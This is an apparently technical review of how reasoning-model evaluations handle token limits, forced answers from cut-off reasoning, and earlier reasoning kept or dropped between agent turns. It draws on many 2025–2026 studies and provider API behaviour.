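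Apple's revised paper removed Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. Shojaee and colleagues defended the rest of their results by looking at where models made their first mistake. With 10 disks, this was typically within the first 100 or so of 1,023 moves, long before the models could have run out of tokens. This is good evidence that the token limit did not cut those solutions short, but weaker evidence against Chan's explanation, because a model that writes out moves without working through them would also make early mistakes.

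Several later experiments removed the need for a long response. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Hanoi moves at a time and gave it the current position with each request. It still failed consistently at around eight disks. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, the same model succeeded with as many as 100 pairs and a boat that held four. The hardest cases were four or five pairs with a boat that held three, which have few valid solutions. In a separate Hanoi test with a limit of 30,000 tokens, *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) found no cut-off responses and concluded that the token limit was not the main constraint.

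Small mistakes that add up over many moves can explain much of the collapse. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right has only about a 36% chance of completing 1,023 moves without an error. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, corrected such mistakes by asking for one move at a time and sampling answers until one was $k$ votes ahead. If each vote is right with probability $p$ and all wrong votes agree, the right move wins with probability

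$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}.$$

With $p = 99\%$, a lead of three votes gives about one error per million moves, and a lead of four gives about one per hundred million. The system solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error, and it did not need a leading reasoning model.

Voting works less well when a model keeps making the same mistake. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the solution strategy and asked for single moves in Checkers Jumping, another of Apple's puzzles. Most moves caused almost no errors, but o4-mini got a few of them wrong more than half the time on the larger boards, so adding votes only made the wrong move more likely to win. Each request required very little work, so a shortage of tokens cannot explain these errors. The model could solve larger boards when it was made to look several moves ahead.

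Some of the problem remains in newer models. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested frontier models on problems that required increasingly long chains of steps. Without tools, accuracy still collapsed on the longest chains, even though all of those requests completed. Letting the models write and run code greatly reduced the collapse.

These experiments mostly settle the narrower dispute. Some of Apple's original puzzles were impossible to solve or too long to write out, so a zero on them was not evidence of poor reasoning. At around 8 to 10 disks, models did fail to produce a correct list, but these failures came from execution mistakes and from models declining to work through the moves, as well as from any weakness in planning. They are therefore poor evidence of a general barrier to reasoning. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons*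 (2026) reports that reasoning models won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad soon afterwards, though later research also found models using superficial shortcuts on visual puzzles.

### When running out of tokens is a fair failure

Marking an unfinished response wrong is fair if the token or time limit is part of the task. A company that can afford only 2,000 tokens per question, or needs an answer within a few seconds, gets no value from a response that would have been right after 10,000 tokens. The score then measures how often the company would get a right answer. Guedes de Souza and Panisson consider accuracy under a limit as legitimate a measure as accuracy with enough tokens, provided the evaluator states the limit.

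The token limit must also be high enough for a correct answer to fit. A limit of 64,000 tokens is enough for the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks, since the list of moves takes about 10,000 tokens and leaves plenty of room for reasoning, but it is too low for fifteen disks. For most benchmarks, the evaluator can't calculate the necessary length in advance, but can do a trial run with a much higher limit and count how many correct responses the planned limit would have excluded.

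If the prompt doesn't state the length limit, a cut-off response shows that the model's usual reasoning is too long to fit, but not that the model couldn't have reasoned more briefly. An evaluator who wants to test whether a model can reason within the limit has to state it in the prompt and give every model the same instruction.

An unfinished response also counts against the model's ability mainly when the model is stuck in a loop. If a response repeats itself until it reaches a limit many times longer than the usual solution, more tokens are unlikely to help. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how reasoning on hard puzzles degraded into repetition despite large token allowances. If the reasoning is hidden, the evaluator can only test for a loop by raising the limit and seeing whether the model answers.

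## Forcing a model to answer from unfinished reasoning

Instead of scoring an empty response, an evaluator can force the model to answer, but the accuracy of forced answers depends partly on how the evaluator asks for them.

The method became common in 2025. In *LLM Complexity*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) take it from s1, a 2025 paper in which Muennighoff and others called it "budget forcing". Alibaba documented a similar procedure for its Qwen3 models. When generation reaches a limit, the software stops it and closes the reasoning with a sentence about limited time, and the model then writes its answer.

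Some servers now have a built-in way to cut off a model's reasoning and make it answer. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) used vLLM's version to end reasoning after 32,000 tokens. Without a cap, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B never stopped reasoning on some prompts, and their benchmark scores were close to zero. Alibaba publishes no recommended limit for models of this size, so the report describes its choice of 32,000 as arbitrary.

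### Four ways to get an answer

Suppose a 300-token limit stops the model's work on the pencil question just after it writes 408, before it subtracts the 39 pencils. An evaluator can get an answer from this text in four ways.

One method is to close the reasoning in place. After the question, the software inserts the unfinished reasoning as the start of the model's turn, then adds the closing tag and a cue such as "Final answer:". The model continues from there. *CALM* (2026), which proposes a way to shorten reasoning, uses the cue "The final answer is \boxed" and allows up to 2,048 tokens for the answer. If the model has already closed its reasoning, *CALM* adds only the cue, so the same words introduce the answer whether or not the reasoning was finished.

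The evaluator can also put the unfinished reasoning into a second request, with reasoning mode off and a separate token budget for the answer. Jo and colleagues' Answer Regeneration works this way. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) used a strict version for five of the seven models it tested. The request described the text as the model's own unfinished reasoning, asked for an option letter and a confidence score, and allowed at most 48 tokens.

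An evaluator can ask for the answer in a follow-up message in the same conversation. This works only if the interface keeps the earlier reasoning in the conversation. Otherwise, the model has to start again from the question.

The last possibility is to give the question and the unfinished reasoning to another model and score that model's answer.

The number of tokens allowed for the answer matters in all of these, because a model with enough tokens can continue reasoning in its answer after the cut. A model that must reply to the pencil question with a single number may give 408, but with 256 tokens it can subtract 39 in its answer and get 369.

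### Which procedures work with closed models

To close the reasoning in place, an evaluator needs the raw reasoning and permission to write the start of the model's turn. Anyone who runs an open-weight model has both. Wu and colleagues tested only open-weight models because they needed the full reasoning.

Anthropic withholds Claude's raw reasoning, and recent Claude models reject a prefill, which is an opening for the response that the customer writes and the model continues. *Prefill Claude's response*, an older Anthropic guide, recommended prefills for skipping preambles and enforcing an output format, but even then they did not work with extended thinking. According to Anthropic, Claude 4.6 and later models and Claude Mythos Preview return an error for any prefilled response, whether thinking is on or off. Writing a cue to answer into a thinking block doesn't work either, because the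 API ignores text that a customer adds to an omitted block, and customers may not edit the blocks in the latest response.

In principle, the customer can still send a follow-up message by returning the encrypted thinking and adding a new user turn. Anthropic describes this as the way to continue a response that ran out of tokens soon after a tool call. But a follow-up message cannot force every Claude model to answer immediately. Thinking is always on for some models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, so they may reason again and reach the limit again.

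On some Claude models, an evaluator could get around this by defining a tool whose only input is the answer and forcing the model to call it. The response then begins with the tool call and has no thinking block. Claude Opus 5 accepts forced tool calls, but Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 reject them.

| Procedure | Raw reasoning needed | Evaluator writes part of the model's turn |
|---|---|---|
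| Close the reasoning in place | Yes | Yes |
| Second request with its own budget | Yes | No |
| Follow-up message | No, if the provider accepts encrypted reasoning back | No |
| Another model reads the reasoning | Yes | No |
| Reasoning limit built into the server | No | No, but the evaluator must control the server |

An evaluator could include the provider's summary in a second request, or give it to another model, in place of the raw reasoning, but the answer would then depend on whether the summariser had kept the result the model was working with. Most forced-answer methods are therefore unavailable or hard to interpret for closed models, and nearly all the evidence below comes from open-weight models.

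### Choosing an option, writing an answer and finishing

Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, separate three readings of what a model would answer:

- **Candidate choice:** the software closes the reasoning and compares the probabilities of the option letters at the next position. The model writes nothing.
- **Generated forced answer:** the software closes the reasoning and the model writes an answer freely.
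- **Natural answer:** the model closes its own reasoning and answers without interruption.

Picking the answer letter the model gives the highest probability always produces an answer, however unsure the model is. A generated answer may not include a readable option, and a model left to finish reasoning on its own may never answer.

Carlon and colleagues replayed finished reasoning from several models and found that the candidate choice matched the natural answer on 98.3% to 100% of questions, so it is a good stand-in when the reasoning is complete. The same check can't be done on unfinished reasoning, because the model has not yet given a natural answer to compare with.

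Formatting can also distort which candidate answer a model chooses. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues, 2026) cut reasoning at each tenth of its length and took the most probable letter as the model's answer. For most models, accuracy rose with the amount of reasoning, but Qwen3-8B did substantially worse with all of its reasoning than with 90% of it. In 27% of cases, its reasoning contained the command for a boxed answer, which pushed the model towards the letter A. An evaluator who tested only complete reasoning would have attributed the lower accuracy to the model's ability.

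How the answer is obtained can also matter on free-form questions. *VERS* (2026) let a model reason on each of 387 questions until four candidate answers in a row agreed, which took a median of about 540 tokens. Closing the reasoning there and having the model write an answer gave 49.4% accuracy, while returning the answer the candidates agreed on gave about 39.5%. Both scores come from the same reasoning, so the roughly 10-point difference is due entirely to how the answer was obtained.

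### How much accuracy forcing recovers

Forced answers become more accurate as the model is given more of its reasoning. Ballon and colleagues tested five open-weight models from the Qwen3 and gpt-oss families. On GPQA-Diamond, the models scored between 30.8% and 42.3% with no reasoning and between 49.0% and 73.1% with all of it. On MMLU-Pro, the range rose from 40.4–50.4% to 61.1–79.4%. Accuracy rose most steeply in the last 40% of the reasoning, so cutting the reasoning off halfway loses more than half the improvement.

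Ballon and colleagues also checked that the content of the reasoning produced the gains. They replaced it with other text of the same length and compared the results with the score for no reasoning:

| Text in place of the reasoning | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| The model's own reasoning | +18.1 to +33.1 |
| The same tokens in random order | +0.3 to +10.8 |
| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 |
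| Reasoning about a different question | −18.4 to +3.0 |

A forced answer therefore draws on what the model has worked out about the question. Longer text alone does not improve the answer, and reasoning about the wrong question can make it much worse.

Wang and colleagues measured forced answers from seven newer models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.7 Plus and GPT-OSS 120B, in 15,377 runs across five multiple-choice benchmarks. They saved the full reasoning, cut it at various lengths and collected an answer from each cut. If a model had finished within a given length, they kept its natural answer. For comparison, they gave about the last 1,000 tokens before each cut to Jev, a "decision model" from TypeSafe AI that scores a fixed set of options without writing text.

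| Reasoning tokens allowed | Model's own forced answer | Answer from Jev |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.4% | 68.0% |
| 500 | 65.5% | 73.9% |
| 1,500 | 71.7% | 75.8% |
| 4,000 | 75.0% | 76.5% |
| 16,000 | 76.8% | 77.0% |

Without a cutoff, the models averaged 76.9%. Forcing answers at 1,500 tokens therefore lowered the average by about 5 points and cost 38% as much as the full runs. The drop varied widely between benchmarks. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the score fell only from 95.1% to 94.1%, while on GPQA-Diamond it fell from 88.3% to 72.9%.

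The scores at higher limits are weak evidence about forcing because most models had finished by then. Even at 1,500 tokens, only about 42% of runs were unfinished. The forced answers in those runs were right 56.4% of the time.

### Separate budgets for reasoning and answer

Nie and colleagues tested whether a separate answer budget would recover the points that Qwen3-8B lost to cut-offs on MATH-500. Their procedure, split-budget generation, had three steps:

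1. The model tried each question with thinking off and a limit of 512 tokens. If it finished, that answer stood.
2. The model tried the remaining questions with thinking on, under a limit of 2,048 or 4,096 tokens. If it finished, that answer stood.
3. If it did not finish, a second request with thinking off received the unfinished reasoning and had 256 tokens for the answer.

They compared this with a version in which the reasoning and answer shared one limit.

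| Thinking limit | Shared limit | Separate answer budget | Forced answers, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 tokens | 55.0% | 67.2% | 259 |
| 4,096 tokens | 71.8% | 74.0% | 157 |

At the lower limit, the 12.2-point gain is 61 more correct answers, or about 24 for every 100 questions that needed a forced answer. At the higher limit, the gain was 11 correct answers, or about 7 per 100. The shared-limit version probably lost less at 4,096 tokens because more of the unfinished reasoning already contained a result that an extractor could find. In the formula that splits a score between finished and cut-off responses, forcing raises only the accuracy of the cut-off part.

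The effect was clearest in a pilot on 106 hard questions, none of which the model had finished by 1,024 tokens. The model got 10.4% right when its reasoning and answer shared a token limit, and 35.8% right when the answer had a separate budget and the reasoning was the same length.

This is good evidence that unfinished reasoning often contains enough to answer the question, but weaker evidence that thinking and then forcing an answer is a good use of tokens. With thinking off throughout and a limit of 2,048 tokens, the same model scored 68.4%, slightly more than the 67.2% it scored with the split budget. The split budget did better only at 4,096 tokens, where it scored 74.0%, compared with 68.6% with thinking off.

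When Nie and colleagues raised the answer budget to 512 tokens and added a retry for answers that the extractor could not read, the score at the 4,096-token reasoning limit rose from 74.0% to 78.8%. Some of this improvement may come from better extraction. But 512 tokens is also enough to finish many calculations, so some may come from extra reasoning that the limit does not count.

### Answers that settle early

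Models often continue reasoning long after they have reached the answer they will give. *Concise-9B* (2026) forced an answer at regular intervals along each reasoning trace and found the point after which every forced answer matched the final one. About two thirds of the reasoning came after that point in traces that ended with a correct answer, compared with 59% in traces that ended with a wrong one.

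These figures suggest that an evaluator could cut most reasoning short with little loss of accuracy. However, the evaluator can tell only afterwards when an answer stopped changing. A run of identical answers is an imperfect substitute, because the model may still correct itself. When *VERS* let its model continue after four candidate answers had agreed, accuracy rose from 49.4% to 53.2%, but the model used almost 2,400 more tokens per question. The gain was largest on questions where the agreed answer was wrong.

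### Whether unfinished reasoning misleads a model

A forced answer could be worse than an answer with no reasoning if the unfinished text leads toward a wrong answer. Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026) report such a case in *Broken Chains*. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 53% when they told it to answer directly and 17% when they let it reason but cut its token allowance in half. At 30% of the allowance, it scored 47% answering directly and 7% with reasoning. Su and colleagues conclude that incomplete reasoning actively misleads models.

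The way the limits were set makes this conclusion doubtful. Each limit was 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the measured number of tokens that the model normally used on that benchmark with that style of response. A response that reasons first gives its answer at the end, so a limit of half the usual length will normally cut off the answer, while a direct response can give its answer at the beginning and so keep it under the same percentage limit.

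*Broken Chains* also doesn't describe any step that forces a cut-off model to answer, and it counts only correct final answers as successes. The 17% may therefore be roughly the share of questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 finished before the cut-off and answered correctly. Unfinished reasoning could have misled the model only if the model had answered from it.

There are two other reasons to be cautious about these results. Grok 4.1 still scored 83% with a tenth of its usual tokens, which is hard to explain if the limit stopped its reasoning. The limit may have applied only to that model's visible text. The test also seems to have been small, since the reported scores all fit a set of 30 problems. On a set that size, 17% and 53% would be 5 and 16 right answers.

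Studies that do force an answer mostly find that unfinished reasoning helps. In Wang and colleagues' results, 500 tokens of reasoning raised the average score from 53.4% to 65.5%. Ballon and colleagues found that between 7% and 11% of GPQA-Diamond questions, and between 4% and 5% of MMLU-Pro questions, went from right with no reasoning to wrong with full reasoning, but far more went from wrong to right. Unfinished reasoning can mislead a model on particular questions, but the large drops in *Broken Chains* are more likely to come from missing answers.

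### When the closing tag does not stop the reasoning

Inserting a closing tag makes the response look as if the model has moved on to its answer, but the model sometimes keeps reasoning. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, looked for responses in which the model later generated its own closing tag. They tested four open-weight models on five benchmarks, using two methods for stopping the reasoning early. One stopped it when a trial answer had a high enough probability, and the other when successive trial answers agreed.

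| Model | Stop on a confident answer | Stop on agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B | 16.3% | 28.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 33.9% | 22.8% |

The percentages are the average share of responses with a second tag. Model size alone does not explain the variation, since the two 14-billion-parameter models differ so much.

Koh and colleagues looked more closely at the 14B DeepSeek model on MATH-500. The model never generated a second closing tag when it ended its reasoning by itself. When the software inserted the tag, the model was more likely to generate another one the more reasoning the cut removed, and the rate reached about 40% when the cut removed at least nine tenths of the reasoning. A forced answer is therefore most likely to contain more reasoning when the limit is tight.

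The extra text can be longer than the answer. In the affected AIME responses from the same model, the median length was 4,674 tokens between the inserted tag and the model's own tag, and 463 tokens after the model's own tag. The text between the tags contained the word "Wait" a median of 22 times, which is typical of reasoning still under way. An evaluation that reported these answers as the result of a fixed reasoning limit would understate the number of tokens used to produce them.

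This continued reasoning seems to raise accuracy. Koh and colleagues adjusted the model so that it gave more weight to the inserted tag while writing its answer. Among 99 affected responses on MATH-500, the share with a second tag fell from 100% to 19.2%, and accuracy fell from 91.9% to 79.8%. Among 44 on GSM8K, accuracy fell from 84.1% to 68.2%. The other three benchmarks had too few affected responses to show much.

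A harness can detect renewed reasoning by searching the answer for another closing tag and recording the answer's length. A strict limit on the answer, such as the 48 tokens that Wang and colleagues allowed, prevents thousands of tokens of extra reasoning, but a model that resumes reasoning may reach the limit before it gives a readable answer. A reasoning parser that splits the text at the first closing tag would put all the renewed reasoning into the answer field.

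### When another model gives the answer

In Wang and colleagues' experiment, Jev gave better answers than the models that had done the reasoning. With a limit of 1,500 tokens, it led by 4.1 points overall and by 8.6 points on questions where the limit cut off the reasoning. After a correction for multiple comparisons, its lead was significant in 17 of the 35 combinations of model and benchmark, and it was not significantly behind in any.

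In this comparison, the reasoning models usually received all of their unfinished reasoning, but Jev received only the end of it. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the test on 6,500 unfinished runs, giving Jev and the reasoning models the same text. Jev led by 8.0 points when both had roughly the last 1,000 tokens and by 8.4 when both had everything, so the amount of text does not explain its lead.

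Jev's own knowledge explains much of it. Given only the question and no reasoning, Jev scored 78.3% on GPQA-Diamond, while the reasoning models averaged 72.9% when they answered from 1,500 tokens of their own reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, the figures were 84.5% and 84.3%. This is good for users who want a correct answer with little computation, but it means that an evaluator trying to measure the reasoning model gets a score that partly reflects Jev's knowledge.

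The reasoning helped much more on MedXpertQA, a harder set of medical questions. Jev scored 32.2% there from the question alone and 49.9% with the unfinished reasoning. An evaluator who uses an outside reader should therefore report the reader's score without the reasoning for each benchmark.

When the reasoning was complete, Jev chose the same option as the reasoning model 99.1% of the time on average. But on MedXpertQA, Jev was right and MiniMax M3 wrong on 17 questions, and the reverse was true on 3. A reader can therefore score higher than the model even when the reasoning is finished.

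A model that answers from another model's unfinished reasoning can also repeat its mistakes. Ballon and colleagues took unfinished reasoning that had led one model to a wrong answer and gave it to a second model, usually a stronger one. On GPQA-Diamond, when the second model had to answer immediately after the first 20% of the reasoning, it was right in 21% to 34% of cases. After the first 80%, it was right in only 16% to 25% of cases and repeated the first model's wrong answer in 50% to 66%.

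The second model recovered more often when it could continue reasoning before it answered. Starting from the first 20% of the reasoning, it was right in 43% to 68% of cases. Letting it continue may be the best way to get a right answer, but the evaluation then mostly tests the second model.

### What a forced score measures

A forced score measures the accuracy of a whole procedure, which includes the model, the number of tokens it reasons for, the text that closes its reasoning, the answer budget, and the method used to read the answer. The score is useful for studying how much a model has worked out by a certain point. A company can also use it to estimate how accurate its product will be if the product forces answers in the same way. If the product stops at the limit instead, users will get empty responses in cases where the forced score counted an answer.

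Counting forced answers can raise a score substantially. Carlon and colleagues limited Qwen3-14B to 512 reasoning tokens on 500 MMLU-Pro questions and forced an answer whenever the model had not finished. It scored 59.7%, with 18.2 points from finished answers and 41.5 from forced ones. An evaluator who marked unfinished responses wrong would have reported 18.2%.

They then added an instruction to reason concisely and prioritize an early usable answer. The score rose by almost 14 points, to 31.9%, when only finished answers were counted, and by 3.8 points, to 63.5%, when forced answers were included. Most of the first gain came from the model finishing sooner. Much of that change doesn't show up in the forced score, which already includes answers from unfinished reasoning.

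Forcing answers can also reverse which effort setting scores higher. Carlon and colleagues let gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b finish at low or medium effort, then cut off the same model's high-effort reasoning at the same length and forced an answer. The lower setting was ahead in all eight comparisons, by 14.5 to 26.3 points, largely because it had reached a conclusion while the high-effort reasoning was still in progress. High effort can still be more accurate when it has room to finish.

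Mixing the two kinds of answer is a particular problem in a ranking because their proportions differ between models. The table shows Wang and colleagues' averages over the five benchmarks with a limit of 1,500 tokens.

| Model | Natural answer within the limit | Score with forced answers | Score with no cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 76% | 76.5% | 79.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 74% | 74.3% | 78.2% |
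| Qwen3.7 Plus | 47% | 74.3% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 44% | 74.3% | 77.6% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 46% | 73.3% | 78.8% |
| MiniMax M3 | 52% | 69.3% | 75.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 46% | 59.9% | 70.0% |

With no cut, Qwen3.7 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro score almost the same. With forced answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro leads by 2.2 points, and GLM-5.3 Flash drops from third place to fifth. About three quarters of DeepSeek V4 Pro's answers are natural, compared with fewer than half of Qwen3.7 Plus's.

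Wang and colleagues used different forcing procedures for different models. For GLM-5.3 Flash and GPT-OSS 120B, they closed the reasoning in place, added "Answer:" and allowed four tokens. For the other five models, they used the separate request and allowed 48 tokens. GPT-OSS 120B lost more than any other model, but the experiment cannot show whether this was because its unfinished reasoning was less useful or because the four-token procedure worked poorly for it.

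An evaluator who publishes a forced score should therefore label it as one, describe the procedure, and report the number of natural and forced answers for each model, with the accuracy of each group. In Nie and colleagues' run with a 4,096-token limit, for example, the overall score was 74.0%, but the 157 forced answers were right 51.6% of the time and the other 343 were right about 84% of the time.

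## Multi-step tasks and reasoning carried between turns

Unlike a single question, an agent task needs many responses. The model reads its instructions, reasons and calls a tool, such as a command line or a database search. The harness runs the tool and sends back the result, and the model reasons again before its next call. Each request has to include what has happened so far, because the model retains nothing between requests. Harnesses normally resend the instructions, tool calls and results, but they may leave out the earlier reasoning, so two harnesses can give the same model different information for the same task.

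The rules for earlier reasoning depend on where a turn ends. Anthropic counts everything Claude does in reply to a user message as one turn, however many tools it calls. The turn continues after each tool result, and a new one starts when the user sends another message, so a task with one instruction and fifty tool calls is a single turn with many steps.

### What the providers keep

OpenAI's `reasoning.context` setting has two main values. With "current_turn", the model can use its reasoning from earlier steps in the same turn but not from earlier turns. With "all_turns", it can use both. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 models default to "all_turns" and earlier models to "current_turn". An evaluator who runs the same conversation with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 on default settings may therefore give only GPT-5.6 access to its reasoning from earlier turns. Each response includes the mode that applied.

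The setting has no effect unless the harness also makes the earlier reasoning available, either by referring to a stored response or by sending back every output item, including the encrypted ones. OpenAI's server then discards any items the new model isn't allowed to use. Reasoning cannot pass between model families, for example from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6. From GPT-6.2 onwards, the server also discards reasoning if the harness has edited anything before it. Shortening an old tool result to save space triggers this, but deleting the whole item does not. The `input_transformations` field gives the reason for each removal, so a harness that saves this field can detect the loss.

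Anthropic requires the harness to return Claude's thinking blocks unchanged during a turn that uses tools, and recommends returning them across turns too. Recent models, including Opus 4.5 and later, Sonnet 4.6 and later and Haiku 5.5, keep the reasoning from all earlier turns. For older models, including Haiku 4.5, the API removes earlier reasoning when a new turn begins. Changing models partway through can also lose reasoning. For example, Opus 5.5 cannot read Fable 5.1's reasoning, although Fable 5.1 can read Opus 5.5's on Anthropic's own API.

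Thinking can also switch off without an error. If a harness changes the thinking setting mid-turn, for example between a tool call and its result, Anthropic's API accepts the request but disables thinking for it. The API may do the same if the conversation history is incompatible with thinking. The only sign is a response with no thinking block, but Claude also skips thinking on easy steps. Thinking is more likely to have been disabled if the blocks stop for good after a certain step.

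Besides making the answers worse, this fault can stop tool calls from running and make the log misleading. With thinking disabled, Claude Opus 5 occasionally writes a tool call as ordinary text. A harness that looks for tool calls only in their own field would not run it, and the log would appear to show that the model described an action but never took it.

Inspect's `reasoning_history` setting controls how much earlier reasoning it sends back to the model. The options are "none", "last", "all" and "auto" (the default). The UK AI Security Institute suggests "last" when reasoning would otherwise dominate the context window. The provider's rules still apply, so even with "all", GPT-5.5 does not receive reasoning from earlier turns under OpenAI's default. Evaluators should try "none" and "last" on a short Claude run first, because Anthropic expects the thinking blocks back during tool use.

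### Three turns with and without the reasoning

A longer version of the pencil question shows what a model loses when a harness keeps only the visible text. The school has 17 boxes of 24 pencils, gives away 39 pencils, and now asks whether the rest are enough to give 350 pupils one each. The model replies only "yes" or "no".

| Turn | New information | Working with earlier reasoning | Working from visible text only | Reply |
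|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The original question | 408 − 39 = 369, so 19 spare | The same | Yes |
| 2 | 12 pencils are broken | 19 − 12 = 7 spare | 408 − 39 − 12 = 357, so 7 spare | Yes |
| 3 | 8 more pupils arrive | 7 − 8 = −1, so one short | 408 − 39 − 12 = 357, but 358 pupils, so one short | No |

Both versions reach the right answer, but the model without its earlier reasoning has to repeat the whole calculation at every turn. This takes more tokens and gives it more chances to make a mistake or reach the output limit. The test then measures whether the model can work out the result again from a longer list of facts, rather than whether it can update a result it already has.

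How much is lost depends on what the replies contain. If the second reply had been "Yes, with 7 to spare", the visible text would have included the number the model needed.

### The developers' own comparisons

In 2025, two developers published figures on how much keeping earlier reasoning improves results. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on the retail part of Tau-Bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers. According to The Decoder's *Prompting GPT-5 for agentic workflows and advanced coding applications*, the score rose from 73.9% to 78.2% when OpenAI switched from Chat Completions to the Responses API and passed the previous reasoning along. Because the API changed too, the retained reasoning may not account for all of the 4.3-point gain.

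MiniMax (2025), the Chinese developer of the M2 model, reported larger gains on some benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Reasoning kept | Reasoning dropped | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tau² | 87 | 64 | 23 |
| BrowseComp | 44.0 | 31.4 | 12.6 |
| GAIA | 75.7 | 67.9 | 7.8 |
| xBench | 72.0 | 66.0 | 6.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 69.4 | 67.2 | 2.2 |

MiniMax published these figures because it believed many users were running M2 incorrectly. Some applications never sent the reasoning back, and the widely used Chat Completions format had no standard way to do so. MiniMax didn't report margins of error or the number of runs, and it recommended its own API in the same post. The 2.2-point difference on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs to fix, could be due to chance, but the 23-point difference on Tau², another customer-service test, is harder to dismiss.

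M2 may depend on its earlier reasoning because of how it was trained. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes training examples in which reasoning alternates with actions and their results. Removing the reasoning but keeping the actions would give the model input unlike those examples.

### Independent tests

The effect of deleting earlier reasoning varies greatly between models. In *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model*, Li, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models on the multi-turn tasks in BFCL, a tool-calling benchmark. Each task had two to eight turns. They ran every model three times under each of three conditions: keeping all reasoning, deleting the reasoning from all earlier turns, and deleting only the reasoning from the first 40% of turns. They always kept tool calls, tool results and the current turn's reasoning, so the second condition closely resembles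 OpenAI's "current_turn" setting.

| Tasks completed | All reasoning kept | Earlier turns deleted | First 40% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 51.8% | 0.5% | 14.7% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 19.2% | 2.7% | 6.3% |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 29.1% | 27.8% | 23.8% |
| Ling-mini-2.0 | 15.3% | 15.3% | 15.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.4% | 34.9% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 34.4% | 37.4% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3% | 40.5% | 39.2% |
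| R1-Distill-14B | 0.9% | 4.9% | 3.1% |

Deleting the reasoning from earlier turns changed the scores of five of the eight models by no more than 3.1 points, but Baichuan-M2-32B fell from the best score in the table to the worst. Model size does not predict the effect. Of the three 32-billion-parameter models, one lost 51.3 points, one lost 1.3 and one gained 0.2.

The last column matters for harnesses that lose reasoning partway through a run, as they might after changing models or editing an old tool result. Li and colleagues count GLM-Z1-32B among the models that deletion hardly affects, but its score fell 5.3 points when only the early reasoning was removed. That drop is about twice the margin of error they report for the model's other comparison.

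In the logs, runs with similar scores can differ greatly in behaviour. On one task, Qwen3-8B finished in 6 tool calls with its reasoning and in 410 without it. On another, R1-Distill-14B issued the same command to list files 418 times after losing its early reasoning. Baichuan-M2-32B tended to fail by stopping, and in one example it changed directory and then did nothing more. The researchers think the reasoning helps mainly by keeping such models on track, rather than by storing facts they need. Alternatively, a model that sees its earlier turns without reasoning may copy that pattern and stop reasoning properly.

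Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, also used BFCL's multi-turn tasks but found that keeping the reasoning raised the scores of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B by roughly 3 to 5 points. For Qwen3-8B, this conflicts with the near-zero effect in the table. Both studies averaged three runs, so chance is not an obvious explanation, but differences between the harnesses may explain the conflict. Liu and colleagues found that models scored 6 to 8 points higher when the harness sent the history as separate messages in their native format than when it pasted the whole history into one user message.

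Dropping reasoning can also appear to help. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, ran DeepSeek V4 Flash on 80 office, coding, security and web tasks. Deleting all past reasoning raised the average score from 62.7 to 71.8. Most of the gain came from the security tasks, whose score rose by 23 points, while the coding score barely changed. Deleting a random 5% of the reasoning tokens raised the security score by 20 points. Since this small deletion helped almost as much as deleting everything, the reasoning itself probably wasn't what had lowered the original score. An unusually poor baseline run could produce the same pattern.

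Their larger test, on 260 tasks, supports this doubt. A method that removed about 80% of each step's reasoning blocks raised the average score from 69.9 to 71.8, but only the security score rose, by 22.9 points, and the other three fell. The average of those three, weighted by number of tasks, fell from about 76.5 to 72.1.

Wang, Luo and colleagues ran a more informative experiment, in which they continued from saved points in a task so that only the reasoning differed. The score was 0.872 with the full history and also with only the latest reasoning. It fell to 0.760 without the latest reasoning and to 0.675 with none. But once the model had written the relevant code to a file, clearing the reasoning made no difference. As in the pencil conversation, earlier reasoning matters while it is the only record of a result, and matters much less once the result is in a file, a tool's output or a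 visible reply.

Keeping earlier reasoning may have a different effect in long conversations without tools. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) tested Qwen3.8-Flash on dialogues where it had to achieve a goal with another speaker. When the model kept its earlier reasoning, it did worse on average at social goals, emotional support and persuading people to donate, and slightly better at bargaining. According to the same paper, DeepSeek V4 Flash retains earlier reasoning only when tools are involved, so a harness could not have run that comparison on it through the normal interface.

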